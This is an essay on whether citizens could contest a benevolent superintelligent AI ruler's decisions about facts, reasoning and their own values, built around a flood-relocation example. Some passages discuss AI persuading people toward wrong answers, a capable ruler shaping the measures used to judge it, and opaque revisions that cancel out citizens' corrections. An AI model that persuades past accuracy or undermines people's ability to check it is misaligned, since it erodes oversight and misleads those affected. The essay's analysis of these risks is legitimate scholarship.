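# Challenging a superintelligent ruler on what people value and on what is true

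## The ruler, the decision and the kinds of challenge

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that reasons better than any person or institution. None governs a country today, but suppose one did and meant well by its citizens. This ruler would make binding decisions about where people live, what medical care they get and how they share money and land. It would give reasons for each decision and hear objections from anyone affected. Much political thought deals with rulers who are selfish, careless or ignorant. This ruler would be none of these, so the question is what a citizen could still usefully object to.

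Someone who disputes the ruler's facts or reasoning seems bound to lose, because the ruler knows more and reasons better. She seems to have a stronger case if she says "this decision misreads what I value", since she is talking about herself. Whether her case really is stronger is a question for philosophy of mind and ethics, and partly for psychology and law.

### Contesting a machine's decision today

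The law already lets people contest some decisions that machines make about them. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations may make such decisions only with the person's express consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when EU or national law authorises them, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Where the decision rests on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human step in and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision" (Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*).

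Article 22 sets looser rules for decisions that rest on a law. That law must include "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list a right to contest the decision among them. Nearly all of a superintelligent ruler's orders, such as an order to move house, would rest on a law rather than on a contract with the person affected, so Europe's right to contest a machine's decision would not automatically apply to them.

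The article may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would turn the article from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February. The existing wording stands until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

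Article 22(3) gives a right to contest but does not specify the grounds. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, looked for possible grounds in the responses to a 2019 Australian government paper on AI ethics, which proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm that affects them. The government published 116 responses, and 65 of them touched on this. They came from universities, companies, public bodies, community groups and private individuals. Many respondents thought the proposal was too narrow. They wanted people to be able to object to a system's design, including its training data and decision rules; how an organisation used it; the part that human officials played; and effects on whole groups, such as discrimination.

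All of these grounds concern how the machine works or what it does to people. None of them covers the complaint that a decision gets a person's own values wrong. Perhaps nobody missed it, because a bank that refuses a loan, for example, doesn't claim to be acting on the applicant's deepest wishes. A benevolent ruler does claim something like that, so people can object that it has misjudged their values, an objection a bank seldom faces.

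Several respondents also wanted a human being to have the final say. Against a superintelligent ruler this safeguard loses most of its point, because the reviewer would reason worse than the system under review. (National Australia Bank was already worried in 2019 that human reviewers would bring in bias.)

Respondents also disagreed about what contesting is for. Some treated it as a way to catch faults, and a working group at Monash University warned that without it, failing systems could go undetected for a long time. Others regarded it as a basic democratic right. Under a superintelligent ruler, hearings meant to catch mistakes are worth holding only if citizens sometimes know something the ruler does not. Hearings held as a right might be worthwhile even if citizens never do, though it would be strange to value a right to bring challenges that always fail.

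### Mara's house

Many of the Australian respondents saw an explanation of the decision as a necessary step towards contesting it, because an objector needs something specific to challenge. The ruler explains its decisions, so an objector can write out any of them as an argument with premises and a conclusion.

Take a woman called Mara, who lives beside a river in a house that is prone to flooding. The ruler has a policy for such houses. It moves a resident out if the expected loss from staying is greater than the resident's attachment to the house, and it measures both on a single scale. In Mara's case it starts from these premises:

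- The risk of a ruinous flood is 4%.
- Such a flood would do 100 units of harm.
- Mara's attachment to the house is worth 3 units.

Four per cent of 100 is 4, and 4 is more than 3, so Mara must move. The premises about the flood are factual claims (the 100 units stand for repair bills and injuries). The premise about attachment is a claim about what Mara values. The step from the premises to the order is an inference. Mara can challenge any of the premises or the inference.

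Suppose she has kept records of the river for thirty years and puts the risk at 2%. The expected loss falls to 2, which is less than 3, so she stays. This is a factual challenge, an objection that a decision rests on a false statement about the world.

Mara might instead accept every number but object that the ruler has compared only two options. A builder could remove the risk by raising the house above the flood line, at a cost of 1 unit. Moving costs her 3 and staying put as things are costs an expected 4, so the order to move does not follow once the third option is included. This is an inferential challenge, an objection that the conclusion does not follow from the facts and values given. Mara could recast it as a factual challenge by adding "there are only two options" to the ruler's premises and calling that false. The distinction matters little here because the ruler has the advantage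 in both kinds of challenge. Its flood models are better than Mara's notebooks, and it is unlikely to have overlooked the option of raising the house.

Mara's remaining objection is that her attachment is 6, not 3, which would make the expected loss of 4 too small to justify moving her. This is a values challenge, an objection that a decision rests on a mistake about what the challenger values or prefers. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as staying over moving. A value is something a person cares about that gives her reasons for many of her preferences. For example, Mara's feeling for her family's past might give her reasons to stay in the house, keep the old furniture and turn down a job in another city.

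Lyons and colleagues describe a proposal to give everyone who receives an automated decision a list of the changes that would have reversed it. Mara's list would say that she stays if the risk is 3% or less, if the harm is 75 or less, or if her attachment is 4 or more. She could try to reduce the risk and the harm with sandbags and a pump. She doesn't want to change her attachment, only to have the ruler judge it correctly, and her main evidence is her own account of it.

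### What a misreading can consist in

"You have misread what I value" can mean several things, and they do not all give Mara the same standing to complain.

The ruler may be wrong about what she values. It has seen her repaint the porch every spring and concluded that she loves the building, but she cares about living next door to her brother. An identical house on higher ground would suit someone who loved the building, but it wouldn't give her what she cares about.

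It may have the right value at the wrong strength, which is the dispute over 3 and 6.

The ruler may know what a person values and how strongly, and still misjudge what that value means in a particular case. Suppose it knows that Mara cares a great deal about independence. It reasons that moving to a dry flat would make her more independent, because she would never have to wait for a rescue boat. Mara answers that independence, for her, means running her house on the riverbank herself, even when it floods. The ruler is therefore wrong that moving would make her more independent.

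It may also go wrong in how it weighs her values against other people's claims. Say the ruler agrees that her attachment is 6 but counts it at half, because rescue crews are put in danger for her in every flood. That lowers it to 3, and she has to move after all. Mara objects that the halving is unfair. She may be right, but knowing her own mind does not help her here, because the ruler already agrees with her about how attached she is. They disagree about how much a resident's attachment to home should count against a rescuer's safety, and the rescuer has as good a claim to speak on that as she does.

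### Two sources of the distinction

The idea that disputes about values differ in kind from disputes about facts is old. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave it an influential form in *Ethics and Language* (1944), which distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who differ over the cause of an illness disagree in belief. They cannot both be right, and evidence can show which of them is wrong. Two friends who want to dine together, but at different restaurants, disagree in attitude. They could agree on every fact about both restaurants and still not agree where to go. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Attitudes often depend on beliefs, so settling the facts often brings people's attitudes together, but he saw no guarantee that it always would. When it does not, he thought, people have to resort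 to other kinds of persuasion.

This helps Mara less than she might hope. She and the ruler would disagree in attitude if she wanted her attachment to count and the ruler did not care about it, but the ruler wants to give it its proper place and thinks that the figure is 3. They disagree about what her attitude is, and by Stevenson's test that is a disagreement in belief, even though the belief is about an attitude. Only the complaint about the rescue crews looks like a plain disagreement in attitude.

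The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers an account closer to her case. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he argued that anyone who speaks in earnest claims that what they say is true, that it is right for them to say it under the norms they share with their hearers, and that they mean it. A hearer can reject what is said by disputing any of these claims. In Habermas's example, a professor asks a student in a seminar to fetch a glass of water. The student might reply that the nearest tap is too far away (truth), that professors shouldn't use students as servants (rightness), or that the professor only wants to make the student look bad in front of the others (sincerity).

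Habermas held that people can settle claims to truth and rightness by argument, but not claims to sincerity. Argument cannot prove that Mara means what she says. She shows it by her conduct. She has turned down two good offers for the house, and after each flood she goes back and scrubs the mud off the walls. The ruler therefore cannot win this part of the dispute simply by reasoning better than she does. This helps Mara only a little, because the ruler can observe her conduct too, probably more closely than her neighbours can, and because a person can be sincere about herself and still be mistaken.

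### What is special about speaking for oneself

Philosophers use the word "avowal" for a sincere first-person statement of a present attitude, such as "I want to stay." "I would be miserable in a flat" is a forecast, not an avowal. "I want to stay because I grew up here" combines an avowal with a theory about where the wish came from, and that theory could be wrong even if the wish is real.

It also matters whether the preference Mara avows is final or derived. A final preference is for something she wants for its own sake, and a derived preference is for something she wants because of what she believes it leads to. New facts can correct a derived preference. If she wants to stay only because she thinks her brother needs her next door, and the ruler can show that he is about to emigrate, she loses her reason for staying and would probably admit it. But if she simply wants to live out her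 life in that house, her wish doesn't depend on a belief about consequences that the ruler could disprove. A values challenge is therefore strongest when it rests on a final preference.

First-person authority is the special standing that a person's statements about her own mind have compared with what others say about it. If a neighbour says that Mara wants to stay, people may ask how he knows, but they normally just believe Mara when she says so herself. Most philosophers accept that people have some authority of this kind, but they disagree about what it is. *There's Something About Authority* (Doyle 2021) is a reply to Wolfgang Barz, who had argued that every way of stating the idea makes it either trivial or false.

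Doyle first distinguishes three ideas that discussions of the subject often treat as one. Epistemic privilege means that people are more likely than others to be right about their own minds. A special method is a way of learning about a person's mind that only she can use, as when Mara simply notices that she dreads moving day. Authority is a standing that a person's words have when she talks about her own mind but not when she talks about someone else's.

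None of these implies either of the others. Doyle suggests that introspection might be like an unreliable witness who will speak only to you. Mara would then have a method that only she could use, but it would give her no advantage. The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Peter Carruthers held that people work out their own minds by the same means they use on others. Someone who agrees can still think the method works better in one's own case, if only because, as Ryle observed, each of us is always around to watch what we do. That would be privilege without a special method, though perhaps too little privilege to support any general authority. Authority could also exist alone. On a view that philosophers often trace to Wittgenstein, it comes from the social rules for talking about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of someone who answers "I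 believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't". In ordinary circumstances he has misunderstood how such talk works, whatever evidence he has.

A superintelligent ruler threatens privilege more than it threatens the special method or authority in speech. The special method can survive because the ruler does not feel Mara's dread, however much it learns about her. Authority in speech might survive too, since on Doyle's account her word would stand unless the ruler had grounds for explaining how she went wrong. Privilege is more vulnerable because Doyle defines it by comparing Mara's beliefs about her own mind with her beliefs about other people's. She could know her own mind better than she knows theirs while the ruler knew it better than she did. For her challenge to succeed as a claim to knowledge, she must meet a stronger standard and be more likely than anyone else, including the ruler,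 to be right about what she values.

She also cannot rely on being certain of her own attitudes. Few philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their own attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple counterexample. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him because she trusts him, but he is mistaken, and she does trust her mother. If Kate now says "I distrust my mother", she is sincerely reporting a present attitude and is wrong about it. Some philosophers limit the claim of infallibility to what people find by introspection, which would exclude Kate's case because she took her therapist's word instead. But that limit would help little under a ruler that explains its decisions to everyone, since many people would come to take its word about themselves too.

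### The puzzle

"My attachment to this house is 6" seems to be true or false, just as "the flood risk is 2%" is, though it sounds like a different sort of remark. Its truth depends on the state of Mara's mind, which is part of the world. If the ruler is better than Mara at finding out about rivers and building costs, it should in time also be better than she is at finding out about her, given enough of her letters, purchases and past choices. A values challenge would then be a factual challenge on an unusual topic, and Mara should expect to lose it as she would any other factual challenge.

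Anyone who thinks she should not expect to lose has to say where this argument fails, and Doyle's examples of "authority" suggest where to look. He is an authority on his son's biography because he is well placed to know it, and a ruler with better records could overtake him there. He is also an authority on the length of his son's hair when he is cutting it, and the ruler could not overtake him on that in the same way, because he is the one doing the cutting. Agentialists make a similar claim about the mind. They say that people know their attitudes in a special way because they form them by deciding and judging. Doyle is also, at least in theory, an authority on his son's bedtime, but this authority doesn't depend on knowledge. He gets to set the bedtime even if someone else knows more about children's sleep.

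## Disputes over facts and reasoning

The argument that Mara should expect to lose a values challenge assumes that she loses factual ones, which depends on what counts as losing. Losing could mean that the ruler is right about the flood risk, that it wins the exchange (Mara runs out of replies or her neighbours take its side), or that it gives her good reason to accept its figure. These usually happen together, but not always. A barrister can win the case of a guilty client, and a doctor with an excellent record gives her patient good reason to take the pills even if she is too busy to argue about them.

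Being right would not in itself entitle the ruler to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For now, though, the question is only what Mara should believe.

### How often Mara would be right

Suppose Mara and the ruler each answer a thousand yes-or-no questions about rivers, such as whether the flood risk at a particular house is above 3%. The ruler gets 990 right and Mara, a careful amateur, gets 700. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 304 questions. The ruler will be right on 297 of those and Mara on 7.

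So the better reasoner should win nearly always, but not always. Mara's trouble is that she cannot tell which seven disputes are hers.

Very strong reasoners sometimes make simple mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-generated mathematics papers. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

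### The case for yielding

Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified as a service to that person. An authority is normally legitimate for someone if following its directives helps her act on the reasons she already has better than working things out herself would. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends this account from action to belief. If Mara judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the ruler believes, then its belief should pre-empt her own reasons on the matter, meaning that it replaces them rather than being added to them.

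The main argument for always deferring concerns track records. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) quotes Raz as saying that if I endorse the authority's judgement, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". By deferring every time, Mara cuts her mistakes from 300 to 10. Suppose she defers except in the ten disputes where she feels surest. She comes out ahead only if those ten include at least six of the ruler's seven mistakes, and feeling sure is a poor guide to where they are.

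Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, uses an analogy to explain why Mara's own reasons should drop out altogether instead of just getting less weight. Someone sees widgets that look red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but her impression is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. In the same way, once Mara knows that the ruler has read her notebooks and weighed them better than she can, they no longer give her a separate reason to doubt its figure, even if the figure strikes her as absurd.

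According to Grundmann, pre-emption applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging outside their field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He also exempts some first-person statements. If a doctor concludes from a brain scan that a patient in terrible pain has none, the patient may reject that claim because she has an excellent method of her own for finding out. This exemption is promising for Mara, though knowing what one values over a lifetime may be much harder than noticing a pain.

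Some philosophers doubt that an AI could be an authority of this kind. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that genuine expertise requires understanding, which they think AI systems lack. Majszak and Sartori (2026), replying to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority even if it is not an expert. The track-record argument depends only on error rates, so it would apply whether or not the ruler counts as an expert.

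### The ruler's word as one piece of evidence

The rival view is that people should treat an authority's judgement as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else they know. Lange (2025) defends this total-evidence view for AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*.

Suppose Mara starts with even odds on whether her risk is above 3%. The ruler says it is, but her notebooks are evidence that it is not. If she lets the ruler's judgement replace her own, she should be 99% confident that the risk is above 3%. If she weighs all the evidence, the ruler's word counts 99 to 1 in favour and her notebooks count 7 to 3 against. Together they give odds of about 42 to 1 in favour, or 97.7%, which is 297 disputes out of 304. She should yield on either view.

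Even that small gap disappears if the ruler has already read the notebooks, because its 99% then accounts for them and she would be counting them twice.

The two views can differ widely when she knows something the ruler does not. Suppose that this morning she watched engineers open a relief channel upstream, and that this is a thousand times more likely if the risk is below 3% than if it is above. Weighing everything, she should now be only about 9% confident that the risk is above 3%. Under Zagzebski's principle, taken without qualification, she would have to set aside what she saw. Grundmann's conditions remove that requirement here, so the careful versions of the two views agree in the case that matters most to her.

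Lange's version tells people to defer by default but to hold back in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or repeated error.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Some of these protections are weak against a superintelligent ruler, because no person or institution is comparably reliable and a bias in its reasoning would be hard for Mara to detect. Evidence that she has and the ruler lacks still counts. It also matters which subjects the ruler has proved reliable on, since a good record on rivers does not show that it is reliable about what people value.

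Lange also worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice when a system has gone wrong. That is a reason for citizens to keep up their notebooks and continue lodging objections. Mara can believe the ruler is probably right and still send it her records in case this is one of the seven.

All of this assumes the 99% figure, which a real citizen would have to find out. Placani criticises Raz on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, because Raz's account requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Mara therefore needs a way to check the ruler that doesn't depend on its word.

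### Losing to a proof that anyone can check

The clearest example of such a check comes from mathematics. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two large square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows each. Mathematicians have found faster methods, and the lowest power of n that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Mathematicians had long conjectured that the exponent is 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this would mean computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4.

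Researchers who had expected 2 lost that dispute, but they didn't have to trust OpenAI to accept the result. The proof came with a version in Lean, a computer language in which every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. A fairly simple program can check each step, so checking the proof didn't take the extraordinary reasoner needed to find it. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof independently and ran it through two different checking programs, and it passed both (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

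People still have to check what statement a proof proves. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no whole numbers above zero satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code does not exclude zero, so the statement is false (0 + 0 = 0). Lean would reject any proof of it, but a careless reader might not notice the error. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

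A check can also give someone good reason to yield without giving her understanding. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used models from the AI company Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bets that the proof will stand, because nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one have failed. He also expects that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas, which may take years. Sometimes understanding comes faster, as when OpenAI published its method for multiplying matrices in October 2026 and Shpilka (2026) explained it for human readers before the end of the month, in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit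 algorithm)*.

The ruler could prove to Mara that if the risk is 4%, the harm is 100 and her attachment is 3, then she must move. She could check the proof on paper. If she found a gap in the reasoning she was given, anyone could confirm it, however much better the ruler reasons in general. A challenge to the ruler's inferences is therefore less hopeless than it looks, provided that the ruler writes out its steps.

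But no proof from axioms can establish that the flood risk is 4%. People can test forecasts like this only across many cases. Among a thousand such houses on separate rivers, about 40 should flood if the ruler's figure is right and about 20 if Mara's is. That would be a good test, and a ruler that passed many like it would earn a lot of trust.

Governments make most of their important decisions only rarely. A country reforms its pensions once in a generation, the results take decades, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds two difficulties peculiar to a very capable ruler. The ruler's interventions may change the world so much that people can no longer sensibly compare it with the alternative, and the ruler can anticipate and shape the measures by which people would judge it. In such cases Mara has only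 the ruler's arguments to go on, and how convincing they are may be a poor guide to whether they are right.

### Winning while wrong

An experiment with a much weaker system shows that a debater can be more persuasive without being right more often. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. They gave some of the opponents a few details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. The researchers did not score the arguments for accuracy, but they assigned the sides at random, so GPT-4's advantage can't have come from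 holding the better position.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did measure accuracy, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personal details, which had mattered so much in Salvi's debates, added less than a point. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of the checkable claims it made were inaccurate. In general, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. An honest and well-informed adviser would do the same, so a listener would find it hard to tell the two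 apart.

In the experiment closest to Mara's situation, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. It raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones.

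Experimenters told all of these models which side to take, whereas a ruler that means well would not knowingly argue for a wrong answer. It could still be mistaken, and it would probably argue for its ten mistakes as skillfully as for its 990 correct answers. Hackenburg's results also suggest that people who build or judge such a ruler may make it less accurate if they reward it for getting its decisions accepted. This problem is separate from any effect its arguments might have on people's preferences.

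### Refusing to be argued into it

One response is to stop acting on arguments of this kind, even when one can't find a flaw in them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2019 essay of that name. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him convincing. He then found Velikovsky's critics convincing, then the replies to those critics, and so on. He concluded that, in that field, his feeling of being convinced had no connection with the truth, and that he should ignore the arguments and stick with what most experts believed.

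There is good reasoning behind this, though it may sound obstinate. Suppose the ruler would persuade Mara 95% of the time when it was right and 90% of the time when it was wrong. If she starts out 50% confident that the ruler is right, being persuaded should raise her confidence only to about 51%.

Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. Someone who never acts on a surprising argument cannot learn from the good ones, and a society needs some people who take strange ideas seriously. The policy also favours leaving things as they are, which may not be the cautious choice for a woman whose house floods.

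Learned helplessness also helps Mara less than it helped Alexander, because he could fall back on the experts, and the best expert on Mara's river is the ruler itself. She can discount its eloquence, but its conclusion is separate evidence. If it argues only for what it believes and its beliefs are nearly always true, its settling on 4% is a strong reason to accept 4%. So she still has to rely on the ruler's track record. If the record is good and she can check it, she should accept the ruler's figure even without hearing its arguments. If she can't check it, she can follow the policy and stay unconvinced, but that gives her no reason to think her own figure of 2% is right.

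### What the ruler cannot see

Mara has better grounds than stubbornness for challenging the ruler when she has evidence of her own. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point to argue against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy relies heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. No planner has all this knowledge in one place, and Hayek thought that the statistics sent to planners leave it out. His objection is that planners lack access to the knowledge, so a ruler could not answer it just by reasoning better.

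Grundmann makes a similar point about experts. An astronomer can predict when a comet will return far better than a layperson can, but when the night comes she is no better than anyone else at seeing whether it is there.

Mara's knowledge of the relief channel is of this kind. So is her knowledge of a crack in the cellar wall, or of her brother's plan to emigrate, if he has told only her. But the ruler can put a gauge in the river and a sensor in the cellar, and it doesn't need to reduce the readings to statistics as Hayek's planners did. It can also ask her. Once she has told it about the channel and it has confirmed what she saw, she can't win a second dispute with the same fact.

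A factual challenge would therefore succeed more by giving the ruler new information than by out-arguing it. That is enough to make hearings worth holding, at least at first. Citizens would probably win a fair number of factual challenges against a new ruler with few sensors, and fewer each year as it observed them. How far the number fell would depend partly on how much privacy the ruler left them. A benevolent ruler might decide not to read the brother's messages, for example, and Mara would then keep her advantage on that subject only because the ruler allowed it.

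### Whether a challenge needs rough equals

Rost thinks there is a more basic problem than citizens losing disputes, because theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls's idea of public reason requires governments to justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can assess. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, so citizens need effective ways to contest what their rulers do. Rost argues that citizens who cannot understand the ruler's thinking can neither assess its reasons nor tell when its interference is arbitrary.

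The distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility is important in these disputes. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its developer treated its workings as a trade secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing only with restrictions, including warnings about its limits. People could have understood COMPAS if the developer had disclosed how it worked. Even full disclosure wouldn't help with an incomprehensible ruler, because nobody could follow what it disclosed. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because it would lose its advantage if it had to limit itself to reasoning that humans can follow.

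That last step is too quick, because the matrix proof shows that a reasoner can use all of its powers to find an answer and then hand over something that a much weaker checker can verify. Rost's argument is stronger where no such check exists, and pensions and similar reforms suggest that this is the case in much of government. The usual safeguards may also fail together there. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators who can judge its results and replace its head. Under a superintelligent ruler, all of those safeguards would depend on people judging how well the ruler was doing, which they would be unable to do.

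Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a ruler who outthinks everyone. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results when applied to existing institutions, so they aren't designed to fail everything. That is fair, but it doesn't show that they are the right standards for such a ruler.

The argument applies only partly to values challenges. Mara can say that her attachment is 6 without understanding the flood models. She only needs to see that the decision used 3 and know what the 3 stands for, and the ruler could easily show her that. But if the ruler represented her values in thousands of numbers that matched none of her own words, she could not find the misreading.

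Her position is weaker once she has made the challenge. Suppose the ruler accepts that her attachment is 6, then announces that it has used its latest models to revise the estimated harm from a flood from 100 units to 160. Four per cent of 160 is 6.4, so she still has to move. The new estimate may be honest, but she cannot check whether the ruler raised it to cancel out her correction.

Rost goes further and suggests that a superintelligent ruler might be the only one able to judge whether a measure captures the value it is meant to track. If so, Mara could not even say that 3 was the wrong number. But Rost gives little argument for this, and the suggestion treats what Mara values as another fact for the best reasoner to discover, which is the point in dispute. Rost also holds that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results,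 and that no display of superior ability can override that preference. This is a claim about who should decide, so the ruler cannot refute it by knowing more. But somebody would still have to enforce that preference against a ruler that could always point to the benefits of making more of the decisions itself.

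## The view that self-reports are evidence about preferences

When Mara tells the ruler that her attachment to the house is 6, she may be giving evidence, like a witness in court, about something she is well placed to observe. Many philosophers think of avowals this way, though they disagree about how reliable avowals are. Some hold that people know their own minds better than anyone else does. Others hold that people work out their own minds much as they work out other people's, so a better observer could come to know their minds better than they do. On either view, the ruler should treat her 6 like any other evidence and ask how reliable it is.

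### People as the best witnesses

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. When the public overrules someone on such a matter, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

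Mill trusted majorities more on duties to others than on private life, because on duties to others each voter only has to judge how some kind of conduct would affect him. On private life voters have to judge what is good for somebody else, and he thought they were as likely to be wrong as right. Often they don't consider that person's good at all and simply enforce their own tastes. The Puritans, for example, put down music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were strong enough, and Spain in Mill's day allowed only Catholic public worship.

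A ruler that means well would not ban dancing because it disliked dancing. Mill granted that it is easy to imagine an ideal public that respects people's choices in all uncertain matters, but objected that nobody had ever seen one. If the ruler is like that public, Mill's case rests on the claim about means of knowledge, and he was comparing people with their neighbours and magistrates, who had not read all their letters. He also thought that justice favours leaving a decision to whoever bears its consequences, but that argument doesn't depend on who knows best. Mill would not have treated the house as wholly Mara's business, because he let society act where conduct carries a definite risk of damage to others, and the rescue crews run such a risk.

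Philosophers of mind have tried to explain how people might know their own minds better than others do. On acquaintance accounts, which go back at least to Descartes, people are directly aware of some of their own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with inferring from wet pavement that it rained last night. On this view, Mara is directly aware that she dreads moving day, while the ruler has to infer it from her pulse, her voice and what she tells it.

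Acquaintance is most plausible for sensations such as pain, where many philosophers see no gap between how the thing seems and how it is. Even there, William James argued that direct contact with a feeling isn't enough for knowledge, because the person also has to classify it correctly. Mara might mistake exhaustion for grief about the house. A bigger difficulty is that her attachment, unlike a sensation, consists partly in what she would do and feel in situations that may never arise, such as being offered twice the market price. She cannot be directly aware of all that, and the pang she does feel doesn't measure how much she values the house.

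Inner-sense accounts work better for lasting attitudes. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and the philosopher David Armstrong described a self-scanning process in the brain that produces beliefs about mental states. If Mara's scanner works well, she could be right about her attachment without being able to say how she knows. But on this account, her only advantage is that her scanner is connected to her own mind. Armstrong accepted that one person's scanner could in principle connect to another person's mind. A ruler with a good enough brain scanner might then be able to use the method that seemed available only to Mara.

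Sydney Shoemaker argued that people must have a more direct way of knowing their own minds than watching what they do, because they gain a great deal by telling each other what they think and want. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (Winokur, 2022) sets out his argument. Suppose Mara and her brother are stacking sandbags before a flood. He needs to know where she plans to start, so that he can start somewhere else, and whether she believes the water will come through the garden, so that he can correct her if she is wrong. If she had to discover her own plans by watching what she did, he could usually save time by watching her himself instead of asking.

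Charles Siewert doubted that cooperation requires self-knowledge. He could imagine creatures that show what they want clearly enough to work together without having any beliefs about their own minds. But they couldn't justify their actions to one another. People would soon stop trusting someone whose stated reasons kept failing to match her conduct. John Greco agrees that giving reasons requires self-knowledge, but thinks people can do it despite the ordinary amount of error about themselves. Siewert's version suits Mara's case well, because a hearing is an exchange of reasons and she has to give her own.

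Shoemaker's argument also works against Mara, though, because it compares the effort of asking someone what she wants with the effort of working it out. Asking is nearly always easier for a human listener, but a ruler that could work out what Mara wants faster than she could say it would gain little by asking, however direct her self-knowledge was.

### People as interpreters of themselves

Ryle thought that people learn about themselves in much the same ways they learn about others. He described one of these ways as eavesdropping, in which people hear both what they say aloud and their own silent monologues, which nobody else can hear.

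Krista Lawlor gives an example that Cassam (2015) discusses at length in *What Asymmetry?*. Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that might be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" and notices a sense of ease. She concludes from all this that she does want another child.

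Many philosophers think it obvious that people normally know their own minds without inference. Paul Boghossian gives the example of someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, and immediately knows that she thought this. Cassam replies that the example concerns a passing thought and shows nothing about lasting beliefs and desires. He adds that people can infer things without noticing, so the impression of knowing something directly doesn't prove that they do. He thinks knowledge of oneself and knowledge of others differ in the kinds of evidence they typically rest on. Mara's attachment to her house is much more like Katherine's wish for a child than like a thought about composers.

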